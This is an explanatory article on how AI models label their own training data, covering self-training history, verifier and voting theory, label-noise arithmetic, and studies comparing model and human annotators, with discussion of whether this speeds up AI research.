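# AI models that label their own training data, and what this does to the pace of AI research

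## What labels are for, and the claim that models can supply them

In machine learning, a label is the answer that comes with a training example. The label for a photograph may be the word "cat", and the label for two chatbot replies may record which one a reader preferred. For decades people wrote nearly all labels, but models now write many of them, and developers train new models on the labeled data. Some people who follow the field expect this to speed up AI research, because people no longer have to do a slow and expensive job. That expectation combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence.

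### How a model learns from labelled examples

The standard use of labels is supervised learning. A developer collects labeled examples and has a model guess the label for each one. A training program compares each guess with the correct label and adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the next guess slightly more accurate. It repeats this across the whole collection, often many times. The developer then tests the model on new examples and counts how often its answers match their labels, which were not used in training.

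ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is the best-known set of labelled images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that grew out of it. In 2012 the organisers released about 1.28 million training photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, and entrants ran their trained programs on 100,000 more whose labels the organisers withheld. A neural network trained by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton beat every other entry that year by a wide margin, according to the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). A category is about the simplest label an image can have. An annotator (the person or model that produces a label) can also draw a box around an object, or trace its outline to give a mask, the set of pixels that belong to that object.

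In text, the word "plant" can mean a living thing or a factory. David Yarowsky worked with 7,538 occurrences of it in his 1995 paper, *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*. The right label is "factory" when a company announces that its plant is still operating, and "living thing" when the text mentions plant and animal species. Given enough labelled sentences, a program learns that "union" or "equipment" nearby points to a factory and "flower" to a living thing.

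The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* divides the training of large language models into two phases. During pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of ordinary text. The text itself supplies the correct answer, so people don't have to label it. Human judgement enters largely in the second phase, fine-tuning, when people write example answers or rate the model's own.

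### Why labels were scarce

The first plan for building ImageNet would have taken too long. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017), a set of slides by two of ImageNet's creators, reproduces the estimate. There were 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate photographs each, and three people had to check every photograph. At two photographs a second, the checking would have taken one person 600 million seconds, or 19 years without sleep. ImageNet's creators instead used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can post small paid tasks. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries checked the photographs, and by August 2014 the collection held 14.2 million labelled images.

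Each of these judgements cost very little. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) repeated the ImageNet labelling and paid $1.50 for ten pages of 48 candidate images each, about a third of a cent per image before Amazon's 20% fee. Labelling became expensive when there were many images, or when a label had to be more than a yes or no. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, wanted an outline around every object in photographs of everyday scenes. They labelled 2.5 million objects in 328,000 images, which took more than 70,000 hours. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) puts the time per object at 79 seconds for the outline and 122 seconds for the whole job, including naming the categories and spotting each object. ImageNet's planners had allowed half a second to glance at an image. Outlining also required workers to pass a training task, and only about one in three passed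 COCO's.

ImageNet had several people label each photograph, although using one would have been cheaper, because people make mistakes and even careful people disagree. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that it might take five votes to settle whether a photograph shows a Burmese cat, but far fewer to settle whether it shows a cat. So the system first had at least ten people vote on a sample from each category, used their votes to work out how much consensus that category needed, and then collected votes on each remaining photograph until they reached that consensus. An independent check of a sample found that 99.7% of the photographs belonged in their categories.

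Agreement is how often two annotators give the same label to the same example, and many projects keep paying for labels until it is high enough. For *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), researchers needed to know whether an image showed more than one meaning of an ambiguous word. They started with three annotators per image and went up to nine, requiring 70% agreement at first and 60% at the end, but 9,496 images still fell short. Carelessness may explain some of those failures, but "pot" can mean a flower pot, a teapot or a saucepan, and a picture may not make clear which one it shows.

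A gold label is one that a project treats as correct when it scores other labelers, and experts usually choose it by agreement. Projects use gold labels to catch careless workers. The COCO project, for example, mixed four outlines known to be bad into each batch of 64 and required the worker to find at least three. Projects also use gold labels to compare groups of labelers. Lin and colleagues compared their paid workers with seven experts, all co-authors of the paper, using the experts' majority vote as gold. The experts often disagreed. Eight workers together found more of the categories present than any single expert did, but pooling their answers also let in false positives that later stages had to remove. When a model outscores "humans", the result also depends on which humans, how many of them, and who wrote the gold labels.

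### Early ways round the shortage

The idea of training a machine on its own answers is about sixty years old. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a device that learns to detect a fixed but unknown pattern in noise. With a teacher, the device converges on the best possible detector. When Scudder replaced the teacher with the device's own output, it no longer reached the optimum, but it did almost as well in any practical case. Training a model on labels that it, or an earlier version of it, produced is called self-training. These labels are often called pseudo-labels because, as *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022) explains, they are only "pseudo-correct" compared with the true ones.

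Language processing took up the method in the 1990s to reduce hand labelling. Tagging the 37,232 examples in Yarowsky's study by hand had taken three years. For the word "plant", Yarowsky instead began with two seed words, "life" and "manufacturing", which labelled 188 of the 7,538 examples. A classifier trained on those labelled the rest, kept the labels it was most confident about, retrained on the larger set and repeated the process. Across twelve ambiguous words, starting from two seed words each gave 90.6% accuracy. A longer list of seed words, which a person sorted by meaning in a couple of minutes, gave 95.5%, against 96.1% for the same kind of classifier trained on hand-made labels. Seeds taken from dictionary definitions reached 96.5% with one more rule, that a word tends to keep a single meaning throughout a document. The classifier trained on hand-made labels did not have that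 rule, and without it every version was less accurate than hand labelling, the best of them narrowly. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, had two classifiers label web pages for each other, one using the text of the page and the other the links that pointed to it. They also wanted to reduce human effort, since pages had to be labelled by hand and the web had hundreds of millions of unlabelled ones. Researchers also recognised a problem with all such loops, which Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in the survey *Self-Training*, describe as a snowball effect in which early labelling mistakes cause later ones.

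By the 2020s, people were citing this old economy measure as an example of AI helping to build AI. In July 2022 Thomas Woodside posted *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress*, a list of seven cases, most of them about chips, compilers and code. He argued that recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to make better AI systems) had already begun, and that humans were still the slow part. His December update, *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress*, listed eleven cases from 2022, some repeated from July. In five of the eleven, a model produced the text, puzzles or feedback that models then learned from. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, hosts the later version, *Examples of AI Improving AI*, which had grown to 39 entries by October 2023.

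A list like this shows that the practice exists, but not how much any entry sped anything up. Readers of the July post disagreed about what it implied. One commenter argued that such small gains are what a theory of gradual AI progress would predict. Another replied that theories of a sudden takeoff predict them equally well.

### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

Entries on the list also mix together quite different uses of a model, and evidence about one may not carry over to another.

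A model can label existing data, such as scans or sentences, in which case it supplies only the labels. Jack Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes MedTrinity, a medical dataset for which researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4V caption images and then compared its captions with ones written by people.

A model can also generate the examples themselves, usually called synthetic data. For GameNGen, another project Clark covered, Google had a program learn to play a video game, recorded its sessions, and trained a second model on the recordings to produce the next frame. People can check a caption against a real scan, but when the content is synthetic too, they may have nothing real to check it against.

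Often a strong teacher model labels data for a smaller student model. A company might have its largest model answer a hundred thousand customer questions, then train a cheaper model on the answers. This can save a great deal of money, but it brings the student closer to the teacher and does not improve the best model available.

A model can also label data for its own successor. The December 2022 update includes two such papers from Google and university partners. In one, researchers fine-tuned a language model on its own written reasoning; in the other, they kept only outputs that passed a majority vote. Hopes that AI research will accelerate depend mostly on this arrangement, since a better successor could label data for the version after it. The gain is also hardest to explain here, because the first model could already produce everything in the labels. Projects can combine these arrangements.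 In one DeepMind entry on Woodside's list, a model generates data for retraining a new version of itself, and the process repeats.

### The acceleration claim in five steps

Spelled out, the argument that machine labels speed up AI research runs as follows.

1. Training needs labels. For an image classifier this is plainly so. For a language model it depends on the phase of training, and the evidence to look for is what developers disclose about their training data: which stages use labels, and of what kind.

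2. Human labels are slow and costly. Hours and wages bear on this, and they vary enormously. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) quotes 5 to 25 US cents a task for a Venezuelan annotator working from Medellín, and $30 to $50 an hour for specialists in subjects such as biology. An average price would hide most of what matters here.

3. Models label as well as people do, or better, for less money. Researchers test this by scoring both against gold labels, as they have with GPT-4 as an annotator, and by measuring production lines such as Segment Anything, Meta's project for outlining objects in images. A more direct test trains one model on human labels and another on machine labels and compares the two. There is an old objection to this step. ImageNet's creators considered giving machines a share of the labelling before they found Mechanical Turk,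 and Li and Deng record the case against it: machine-generated datasets "can only match the best algorithms of the time". If that were strictly true, a model could never label its way past itself, and only teacher-to-student training would be worth doing.

4. Labels therefore stop being the bottleneck, the input whose shortage limits output. Lower prices alone do not establish this. One would want to see developers paying people less, or at least running short of something else first. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who interviewed annotators from 30 countries, told the news agency AFP that generative models will go on needing human-verified data for as long as they rely on automated learning. It is also possible that cheap labels for easy work leave developers wanting more of the expensive kind.

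5. Research therefore goes faster. Growth models, forecasts and researchers' own accounts of what holds them up are the evidence here, and all of it is softer than a labelling test. A project that spends a tenth of its time waiting for labels can finish at most a tenth sooner if they become free and instant. The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* pointed to other constraints: computing power for large experiments, the collection of real-world data, and the time experiments take to run. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that shortages of data would slow a runaway acceleration of AI research without stopping it, partly because progress in software consists of getting the same abilities from less data and less computing. That is meant as reassurance for people who expect fast progress,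 but it cuts against the labelling argument too. If research can advance by needing less data, then making data cheaper removes a smaller obstacle than the five steps suggest.

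## Theory: how a model can learn from labels that a model made

Suppose a developer trains a new model on a million photographs labelled by an older one. Every label came from the older model, so it is hard to see how the new model could learn anything the older one did not already know. ImageNet's creators had roughly this worry when they considered machine labelling and decided against it.

A theorem called the data processing inequality seems to limit what a model can learn from labels that a model made. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) applies it to self-training. Let X be the truth about some task, Z₁ the first model and Z₂ its successor, and let I(X; Z) be the number of bits of information that Z contains about X. If the labels come only from Z₁ and random numbers, then I(X; Z₂) ≤ I(X; Z₁), so the successor has at most as much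 information about X as the first model. In practice it usually has a little less, and over many rounds the losses add up to the decline known as model collapse.

The inequality assumes that no outside information enters the loop. Li and colleagues add an outside signal S, such as a program that tests the model's code, and the limit becomes I(X; Z₁) + I(X; S | Z₁). The second term is the information about the task that S adds to what the model already had. So a model can learn something new from machine-made labels if something other than the model helped to choose them.

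Developers have four main ways to get more out of a model's labels. They can have a verifier discard the bad ones, combine several attempts, use patterns in the unlabelled examples, or give the teacher more time or information than the student will have. Voting among attempts and extra time add no information, yet they often help. The inequality covers everything that someone with unlimited computing power could extract from a model. In that sense, a model that answers correctly six times in ten contains the right answer, but a user who asks once may not get it.

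### Filtering by a verifier

If a model proposes 100 labels, 60 of them right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right labels and 10% of the wrong ones, the verifier will accept 54 right labels and 4 wrong ones. The student trains only on these 58 labels, 93% of which are right.

The same calculation is easier to generalise as odds. The odds that the proposer's label is right are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The verifier is nine times as likely to accept a right label as a wrong one, so it multiplies those odds by 9. The result is 13.5, which means that 93% of accepted labels are right. A verifier that accepts 90% of all labels, right or wrong, leaves the odds unchanged. If the verifier is the same model as the proposer, and accepts half of its own wrong labels along with 90% of its right ones, only 73% of the accepted labels are right.

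High average accuracy can hide bad labels on hard questions. Suppose the proposer gets 90% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones, and half the questions are of each kind. With the original verifier, 90% of the accepted labels are correct overall, but only 18% of the accepted labels are for hard questions, and half of those are wrong. The student therefore trains mostly on correct answers to questions the teacher could usually answer already.

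A proof checker is the ideal verifier because it accepts almost no wrong proofs. With one, a proposer that succeeds once in a thousand attempts can still supply correct labels, given enough computing power to run all the attempts. Li and colleagues argue that this is why synthetic data has helped most in mathematics, code and formal reasoning, and that better verification may now matter more than additional data or computing power. In other fields the verifier is usually a person or another model, as in SAM 3, a later version of Meta's Segment Anything.

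### The gap between generating and checking

Filtering works when the verifier recognises right answers more reliably than the proposer produces them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the generation-verification gap, which is the average score of a model's answers after filtering minus the average score before. In the first example above, the gap is 93 minus 60, or 33 percentage points. The paper also defines a relative gap, which divides the gain by the largest possible gain, because a model that is already 99% accurate can gain only one point.

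Song and colleagues measured the gap in open models of many sizes by having each model generate 128 answers to each question and then check its own answers. On school mathematics problems, the smallest models had no gap or a negative one. Among larger models, the relative gap grew with the computing power used in pre-training, provided the researchers used one of the steadier checking methods. On factual questions, there was almost no gap. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of them correctly, and filtering added less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that checking adds little here because a model either learned the fact in training or didn't.

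Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that a model can also recognise a fact that it cannot recall. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could recognise a fact before they could recall it, but in most of them recall caught up once they had seen the fact often enough. Training on unrelated material then damaged recall more than recognition, so the gap between the two reopened.

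The same pattern appeared in commercial models. Asked for basketball scores from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 got half of them right. When the researchers proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. At those rates, keeping only the scores it accepts would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. That estimate is probably too high, because the researchers made up the false scores, and a model may be more likely to accept a wrong score that it generated itself.

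So the gap closes when the proposer catches up with the verifier, and there is no gap where neither can determine the answer. The gap can also be absent because the model is too weak to check answers. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model with one billion parameters often "corrected" right solutions into wrong ones. A model four times larger improved itself on logic puzzles about two or three people, but couldn't give itself useful feedback on puzzles about six to eight. Other groups have reported self-improvement in models with 1.5 billion parameters, so there is no single size threshold. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap is not universal and depends on the problem, the proposer and the verifier.

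### Voting

A developer with no verifier can ask the model the same question several times and keep the most common answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) treats this vote as another form of filtering, with the vote as the verifier.

Three annotators answer a yes/no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, which nearly halves the error rate, from 20% for one annotator to 10.4%.

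Three runs of one model rarely do as well. If a model always gets the same 80% of questions right and the same 20% wrong, voting leaves it at 80%. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) gives formulas for the cases in between, based on the correlation between runs. The correlation is 0 if success on one run doesn't help predict success on the next, and 1 if every run repeats the first. For a model that is 80% accurate with a correlation of 0.5, the formulas give an accuracy between 78.4% and 86.4% for a three-way vote.

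Voting can push accuracy below 80% because it makes a model more consistent, even on questions it usually gets wrong. For example, a model that is always right on two thirds of the questions and right 40% of the time on the rest has an accuracy of 80%. Taking the majority of three votes lowers that 40% to 35%, and total accuracy to 78.4%. At 80% accuracy, voting is certain to help only if the correlation between the runs' errors is below 0.375. Developers can test for this by running the model twice on questions with gold labels. Voting is certain to help if exactly one run is right more than twice as often as both are wrong. The harm can be much greater for small models on hard problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurt small language models on most of the hard science problems tested.

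Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, because wrong answers can differ from one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that even when a model is right only 30% of the time, the correct answer can still win the vote if the model's mistakes all differ. In an older example from the same book, voting over 40 attempts raised the score of Google's PaLM on school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%. This advantage seems smaller for models that reason at length. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. Weighting votes by the model's confidence did not help.

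Using different models is a limited remedy because they make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. By a standard formula, k voters whose errors have an average correlation φ are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent voters. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. Some of the shared "errors" may be fair readings of ambiguous sentences, since the label counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which those people disagreed.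 Even so, all nine models got 51 of the 1,000 items wrong.

Choosing varied models for the panel helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), varied panels gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable but less varied ones on all ten benchmarks. The reduction ranged from about 0.2 wrong answers per 100 on a school mathematics test to 4.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. On that exam, the varied panels also gave slightly fewer correct answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

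### What a noisy label is worth

Developers can also leave the errors in and collect more labels. Suppose a company wants to know what share of its reviews are positive, the true share is near half, and the annotator flips each label at random with probability e. The company then observes a share of e + (1 − 2e) × the true share. To recover the true share, it subtracts e and divides by 1 − 2e, but the division also enlarges the sampling error. Since sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, n noisy labels give about as precise an estimate as n(1 − 2e)² clean ones.

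| Share of labels flipped at random | Clean labels that 1,000 of these are worth |
|---|---|
| 5% | 810 |
| 10% | 640 |
| 20% | 360 |
| 30% | 160 |
| 40% | 40 |
| 50% | 0 |

Suppose a specialist charges 50 cents a label and is wrong 5% of the time, while a model's labels cost one cent each and are wrong 20% of the time. A dollar buys two labels from the specialist, worth 1.6 clean ones, or 100 from the model, worth 36. The model remains the better buy until its labels cost about 22 cents each. If its error rate rose to 45%, though, a dollar's worth of its labels would equal only one clean label, and the specialist would be the better buy.

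Training a classifier follows much the same rule. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird showed in 1988 that the number of examples needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the probability that a label is flipped (Diochnos, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, 2026). Random flips also preserve the ranking of candidate classifiers on average, so with enough data the one that best fits the noisy labels is still the best. In *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019), paying several people to vote on each example takes slightly more labels in total than collecting one label each for a larger number of examples.

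The rule fails for systematic errors. A model that mistakes sarcasm for praise will make the same mistake in the millionth review as in the first. The company's estimate settles on the wrong number, and extra labels only make it look more certain. The guarantees for random flips require every example to be more likely to get the right label than the wrong one, and a systematic mistake breaks that condition. Diochnos also describes a worst case, in which an adversary can replace some of the training examples. To get the classifier's error below 5%, the adversary's share must stay under 4.8%, however much data there is. In the proof, the adversary concentrates the bad examples on one rare kind of case until right and wrong labels for it are equally common, so the learner can't tell which are right.

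Li and colleagues ran into both kinds of error. They had a model score each of 1,000 answers 16 times against a list of requirements, and it gave the same verdicts every time for only 24% of them. Training on those scores worked anyway, because the inconsistencies cancelled out. In another project, they trained a judge on correct solutions from one family of models and incorrect solutions from another. The second family wrote more tersely, so the judge learned to recognise length and style, and its accuracy at judging correctness stalled until they rebalanced the data.

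The errors in machine labels can be almost entirely systematic. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), researchers had models predict how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of those people, so there was almost no random error to average away. In such cases, a price comparison that puts a model's whole error rate into the formula will overstate the model's value.

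### Structure in unlabelled data

Yarowsky's program for telling apart the meanings of "plant" learned largely from which words tend to occur together in unlabelled sentences. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proves that neural networks can learn in a similar way under certain conditions.

Two photographs are neighbours if small changes, such as cropping, can make them nearly identical. The proof assumes that photographs of the same thing are well connected in this way. For example, any small set of dog pictures together with its neighbours must be at least c times as large as the set alone, where c is greater than 1. Under this expansion assumption, the dog pictures that a teacher has mislabelled must have many neighbours that the teacher labelled correctly. The proof also assumes that neighbours nearly always belong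 to the same class.

The developer then trains a student both to match the teacher's labels and to give neighbours the same label. Where the teacher has mislabelled an example, the student can't do both. Correctly labelled neighbours outnumber the mistakes, so the student does better overall by giving the mislabelled example the same label as its neighbours. Wei and colleagues proved that the student's error is at most 2/(c − 1) times the teacher's, plus 2c/(c − 1) times the share of examples that a small change would move into another class. For example, if that share is negligible, c is 6, and the teacher is wrong on 10% of each class, the student is wrong on at most 4%. The theorem requires c to be above 3 and the teacher to be wrong on fewer than a third of the examples in any class.

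The method may fail if the teacher labels every husky a wolf and most of a husky's neighbours are other huskies, because those neighbours then have the same wrong label. It is also hard to check whether real data satisfies the assumption, because the photographs in a training set are too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues instead looked for neighbours among the images that a generator could produce, and found correctly classified ones close to the errors. This is encouraging for images, but it is much less clear what would count as a neighbour of a legal argument. Amini and colleagues describe other theorems on self-training, including one in which adding machine-labelled data does no harm to a simple linear classifier, but these also rest on assumptions about the data.

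### A teacher with more time or more information

Language models, like people, often do better on a problem when they can work through it. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes models as having "hidden knowledge". A model's confidence in an answer is often a fair guide to the answer's quality, but finding the answer it would be most confident in can take a lot of computing. A developer can run that search once, while making the labels, and train a student model to give the answer directly. With majority voting as the search, for example, the teacher model attempts each problem 40 times, and the student learns to reach the most common answer in one attempt.

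DeepMind's AlphaZero, an extreme case of a model learning from its own labels, learned board games from only their rules and games against itself, and became better than any person. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the worked-out consequences of a rule can be new to a learner with limited computing power. By the usual measures of information, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because the rules already determine everything, but according to the paper those measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the compatible point that computation can make more of a fixed stock of information usable without breaking the data processing inequality.

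More computing does not always produce something worth learning. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the results of three simple rules for updating a row of black and white cells, using the same amount of computing for each. The models learned one rule almost immediately and made no progress on another, whose output they could not distinguish from random. They kept learning new patterns only from the third.

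Extra context in a teacher model's prompt adds information to its labels. If the teacher has the product manual in its prompt when it labels customers' questions, a student model trained on those labels can learn some of the manual's contents without seeing it.

### Repeating the loop

Machine labels can speed up research for long only if they keep helping round after round. When Song and colleagues repeated the process, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, in both small and large models. The models' answers also became less varied. Later versions were more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts, but less likely to solve it within many.

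*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) offers an explanation, proved for a simplified statistical model. Filtering helps at first because it reduces variance. In the long run, the model converges to what the verifier treats as correct, so a biased verifier leads it away from the truth. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) had already argued that a good enough verifier can prevent collapse. The newer paper adds that the verifier also limits how accurate the model can become.

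The verifier's standards must also stay fixed as the model changes. Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge on its own verdicts, without telling it what standards to apply. It accepted fewer answers each round until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers had not changed. Each round's criticisms looked reasonable when read alone.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if there is no bound on the possible updates to a program, no checker that always reaches a decision can accept every good update and reject every bad one. The proof constructs an update whose behaviour depends on the checker's own decision. If the list of updates is finite and the test has a limited length, a checker can test every update. Real developers are always in that position, so the theorem restricts what they can guarantee more than what they can achieve.

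### How large is the gap in practice?

None of this theory supplies the numbers that the calculations need. The filtering example assumed a verifier that accepts 90% of right labels and 10% of wrong ones, and general arguments about which tasks are easy to check do not help much in finding the real rates. When Song and colleagues had models check their own solutions to small four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model improved from 9% to 26%, but the next largest stayed at 2%. Models might be expected to gain a lot from such checking, because solving large Sudoku puzzles is thought to be far harder than checking them. Davidson and colleagues found that the usual measure of training progress did not show when a gap was opening or closing.

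To find out whether a model can check X-ray reports or legal summaries, researchers have to test it on examples with true labels. A model can supply some of the labels, but Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judging model is no more capable than the model it judges, no statistical correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

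## Tests of machine labels against human labels

In most comparisons of machine and human labels, researchers give the same texts or images, with the same instructions, to a model and to one or more groups of people. They then count how often each annotator's labels match the gold labels. The people may be crowd workers from websites such as Mechanical Turk, or trained annotators, often students who have practised the task.

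Papers take months to write and models improve in the meantime, so several studies published in 2026 tested models that were already a year old or more. A poor score in one of these studies may be weak evidence about the best models now available.

### ChatGPT against crowd workers in 2023

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, ran an early and often-cited test on 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about how social media companies moderate posts. Annotators decided, for example, whether a tweet was relevant to that subject, which of six topics it discussed, and whether it favoured repealing Section 230, a US law central to content moderation. Political science students trained by the researchers provided the gold labels. The crowd workers were Americans with good records on Mechanical Turk. The model, gpt-3.5-turbo, received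 the students' written instructions and no further training.

ChatGPT was more accurate than the crowd workers on most tasks, by about 25 percentage points on average. Each of its labels cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk.

ChatGPT's accuracy was still modest. When asked whether a text was relevant, a yes-or-no question, it was right 59% to 83% of the time, depending on the collection. The 59% was for tweets from January 2023, which the researchers had added in case ChatGPT remembered older tweets from its training. They blamed that score mainly on their instructions, which had no examples of tweets about the suspension of particular users.

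The crowd workers were also a weak baseline. Two of them gave a text the same label only 56% of the time, compared with 79% for the students. The researchers counted only texts on which two students agreed, which excluded about a fifth of the texts on average, probably the hardest ones. The students' accuracy couldn't be measured because their labels were the gold labels. The test therefore showed that ChatGPT was better than crowd workers on the clearer cases, but not how it compared with trained people.

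Two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91% of the time at the default setting and 97% with less randomness, more often than any of the human labelers agreed with each other. This consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

Also in 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues used language models to label scenes for MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tests whether AI players behave ethically in 134 text adventure games. The games contain more than half a million scenes. On a smaller set that the researchers labelled themselves, GPT-4 did better than crowd workers. Scores in a test like this partly measure how well each annotator understood the researchers' definitions of concepts such as deception and harm.

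### When the gold labels are wrong

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues used models to look for mistakes in labels that other researchers had treated as correct. They chose four datasets labelled for whether one text is factually consistent with another, such as a summary with its source. GPT-4, PaLM 2, and small versions of Llama 3 and Mistral labelled 160 examples from each dataset, and the researchers averaged the models' answers. Where the average differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the example themselves without seeing either answer.

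The models' labels differed from the original labels in 28% of cases on average. In nearly half of those cases, the experts agreed with the models. In one example, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text to be checked said "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label was "inconsistent." The share of wrong labels ranged from 6% in a dataset of paraphrases to 21% in one of dialogues. When the models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, they were right over two thirds of the time.

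Errors like these can make a better annotator look worse. Across the four datasets, about 13% of the original labels were wrong, so an annotator who made no mistakes would score about 87% against them. An annotator who made exactly the same mistakes as the original labellers would score 100%. People who work from the same confusing guidelines may well make the same mistakes, and a model trained on the original labels can learn them.

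DeBERTa-v3, a small model that the researchers had trained on other examples from these datasets, was right 76% of the time according to the original labels but 73% according to the corrected ones. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. On a related measure of how well the models separated consistent texts from inconsistent ones, DeBERTa-v3 fell from second to eighth of nine models, and GPT-4 rose from third to first.

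The corrections somewhat favoured the models, though, because the experts checked only examples where the models' joint answer differed from the original label. Any mistake the models shared with the original labeller stayed in the gold set as a correct answer. The corrections could therefore only raise the joint answer's score, which went from about 72% to 85% by the study's figures. A fairer correction would also have experts check a random sample of the labels that the models agreed with, but that would cost more, and much of the reason for using models was to avoid the cost of experts.

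Nahum and colleagues also paid crowd workers to label 400 of the examples. Pairs of workers agreed 60.5% of the time, but most of that was luck. Researchers correct for luck with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. People choosing at random with the same mix of answers would have agreed about 57% of the time, so the workers' kappa was only 0.07. GPT-4's kappa was 0.71 when the researchers compared the answers it gave to four differently worded prompts. The researchers had deliberately hired crowd workers with minimal qualifications, and they note that more selective projects get better labels.

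### Testing whether a model can replace a person

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether a model is good enough to use, which an accuracy score does not establish. The test needs no gold labels, but it requires at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 examples.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have each labelled the same 100 reviews. For each review, the researcher checks whether Ana's label or the model's agrees better with Ben's and Carla's. Say the model does better on 25 reviews, Ana does better on 15, and they tie on the other 60. Ties count for both, so the model is at least as good as Ana on 85% of reviews, and Ana is at least as good as the model on 75%.

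The model's 10-point lead might be luck. If the model and Ana were equally good, the model would do this well about 6% of the time, just over the usual limit of 5%, so it would fail. But because people cost more, the researcher gives the model an allowance. With an allowance of 10 points, the test checks whether the model is less than 10 points worse than Ana, and the model passes easily. The researcher then repeats the comparison for Ben and for Carla, correcting for the number of comparisons. If the model passes against at least half of the people, the researcher concludes that it can replace a human annotator.

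A model can therefore pass even if it is slightly worse than the people it replaces, as long as the researcher considers the saving worth it. The test also treats the other people's labels as the standard, so if Ben and Carla both miss a sarcastic review, the model gets credit for missing it too.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, with four ways of writing the prompt. On nine of ten datasets, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. This count is lenient because only one of many combinations had to pass, so a researcher with one model and one prompt should expect to fail more often. The commercial models did better than the open ones. Adding examples to the prompt generally helped, but asking the models to reason step by step did not help as much.

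In large crowdsourcing projects, different people usually label different examples, so individual annotators cannot be compared on the same set. *AltRA-Test* (2026) instead repeatedly draws a few human labels for each example and replaces one of them with the model's. The model passes if the labels in these mixed sets agree with each other about as well as those in all-human sets. About 100 examples are often enough for the test. Models passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

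### Which tasks favour models

Models do best when the instructions define every category and the answer can be found in the text. They do worse when the task calls for specialist judgement, exact boundaries or a sense of how different people would react. This pattern has exceptions, and it has changed as models have improved.

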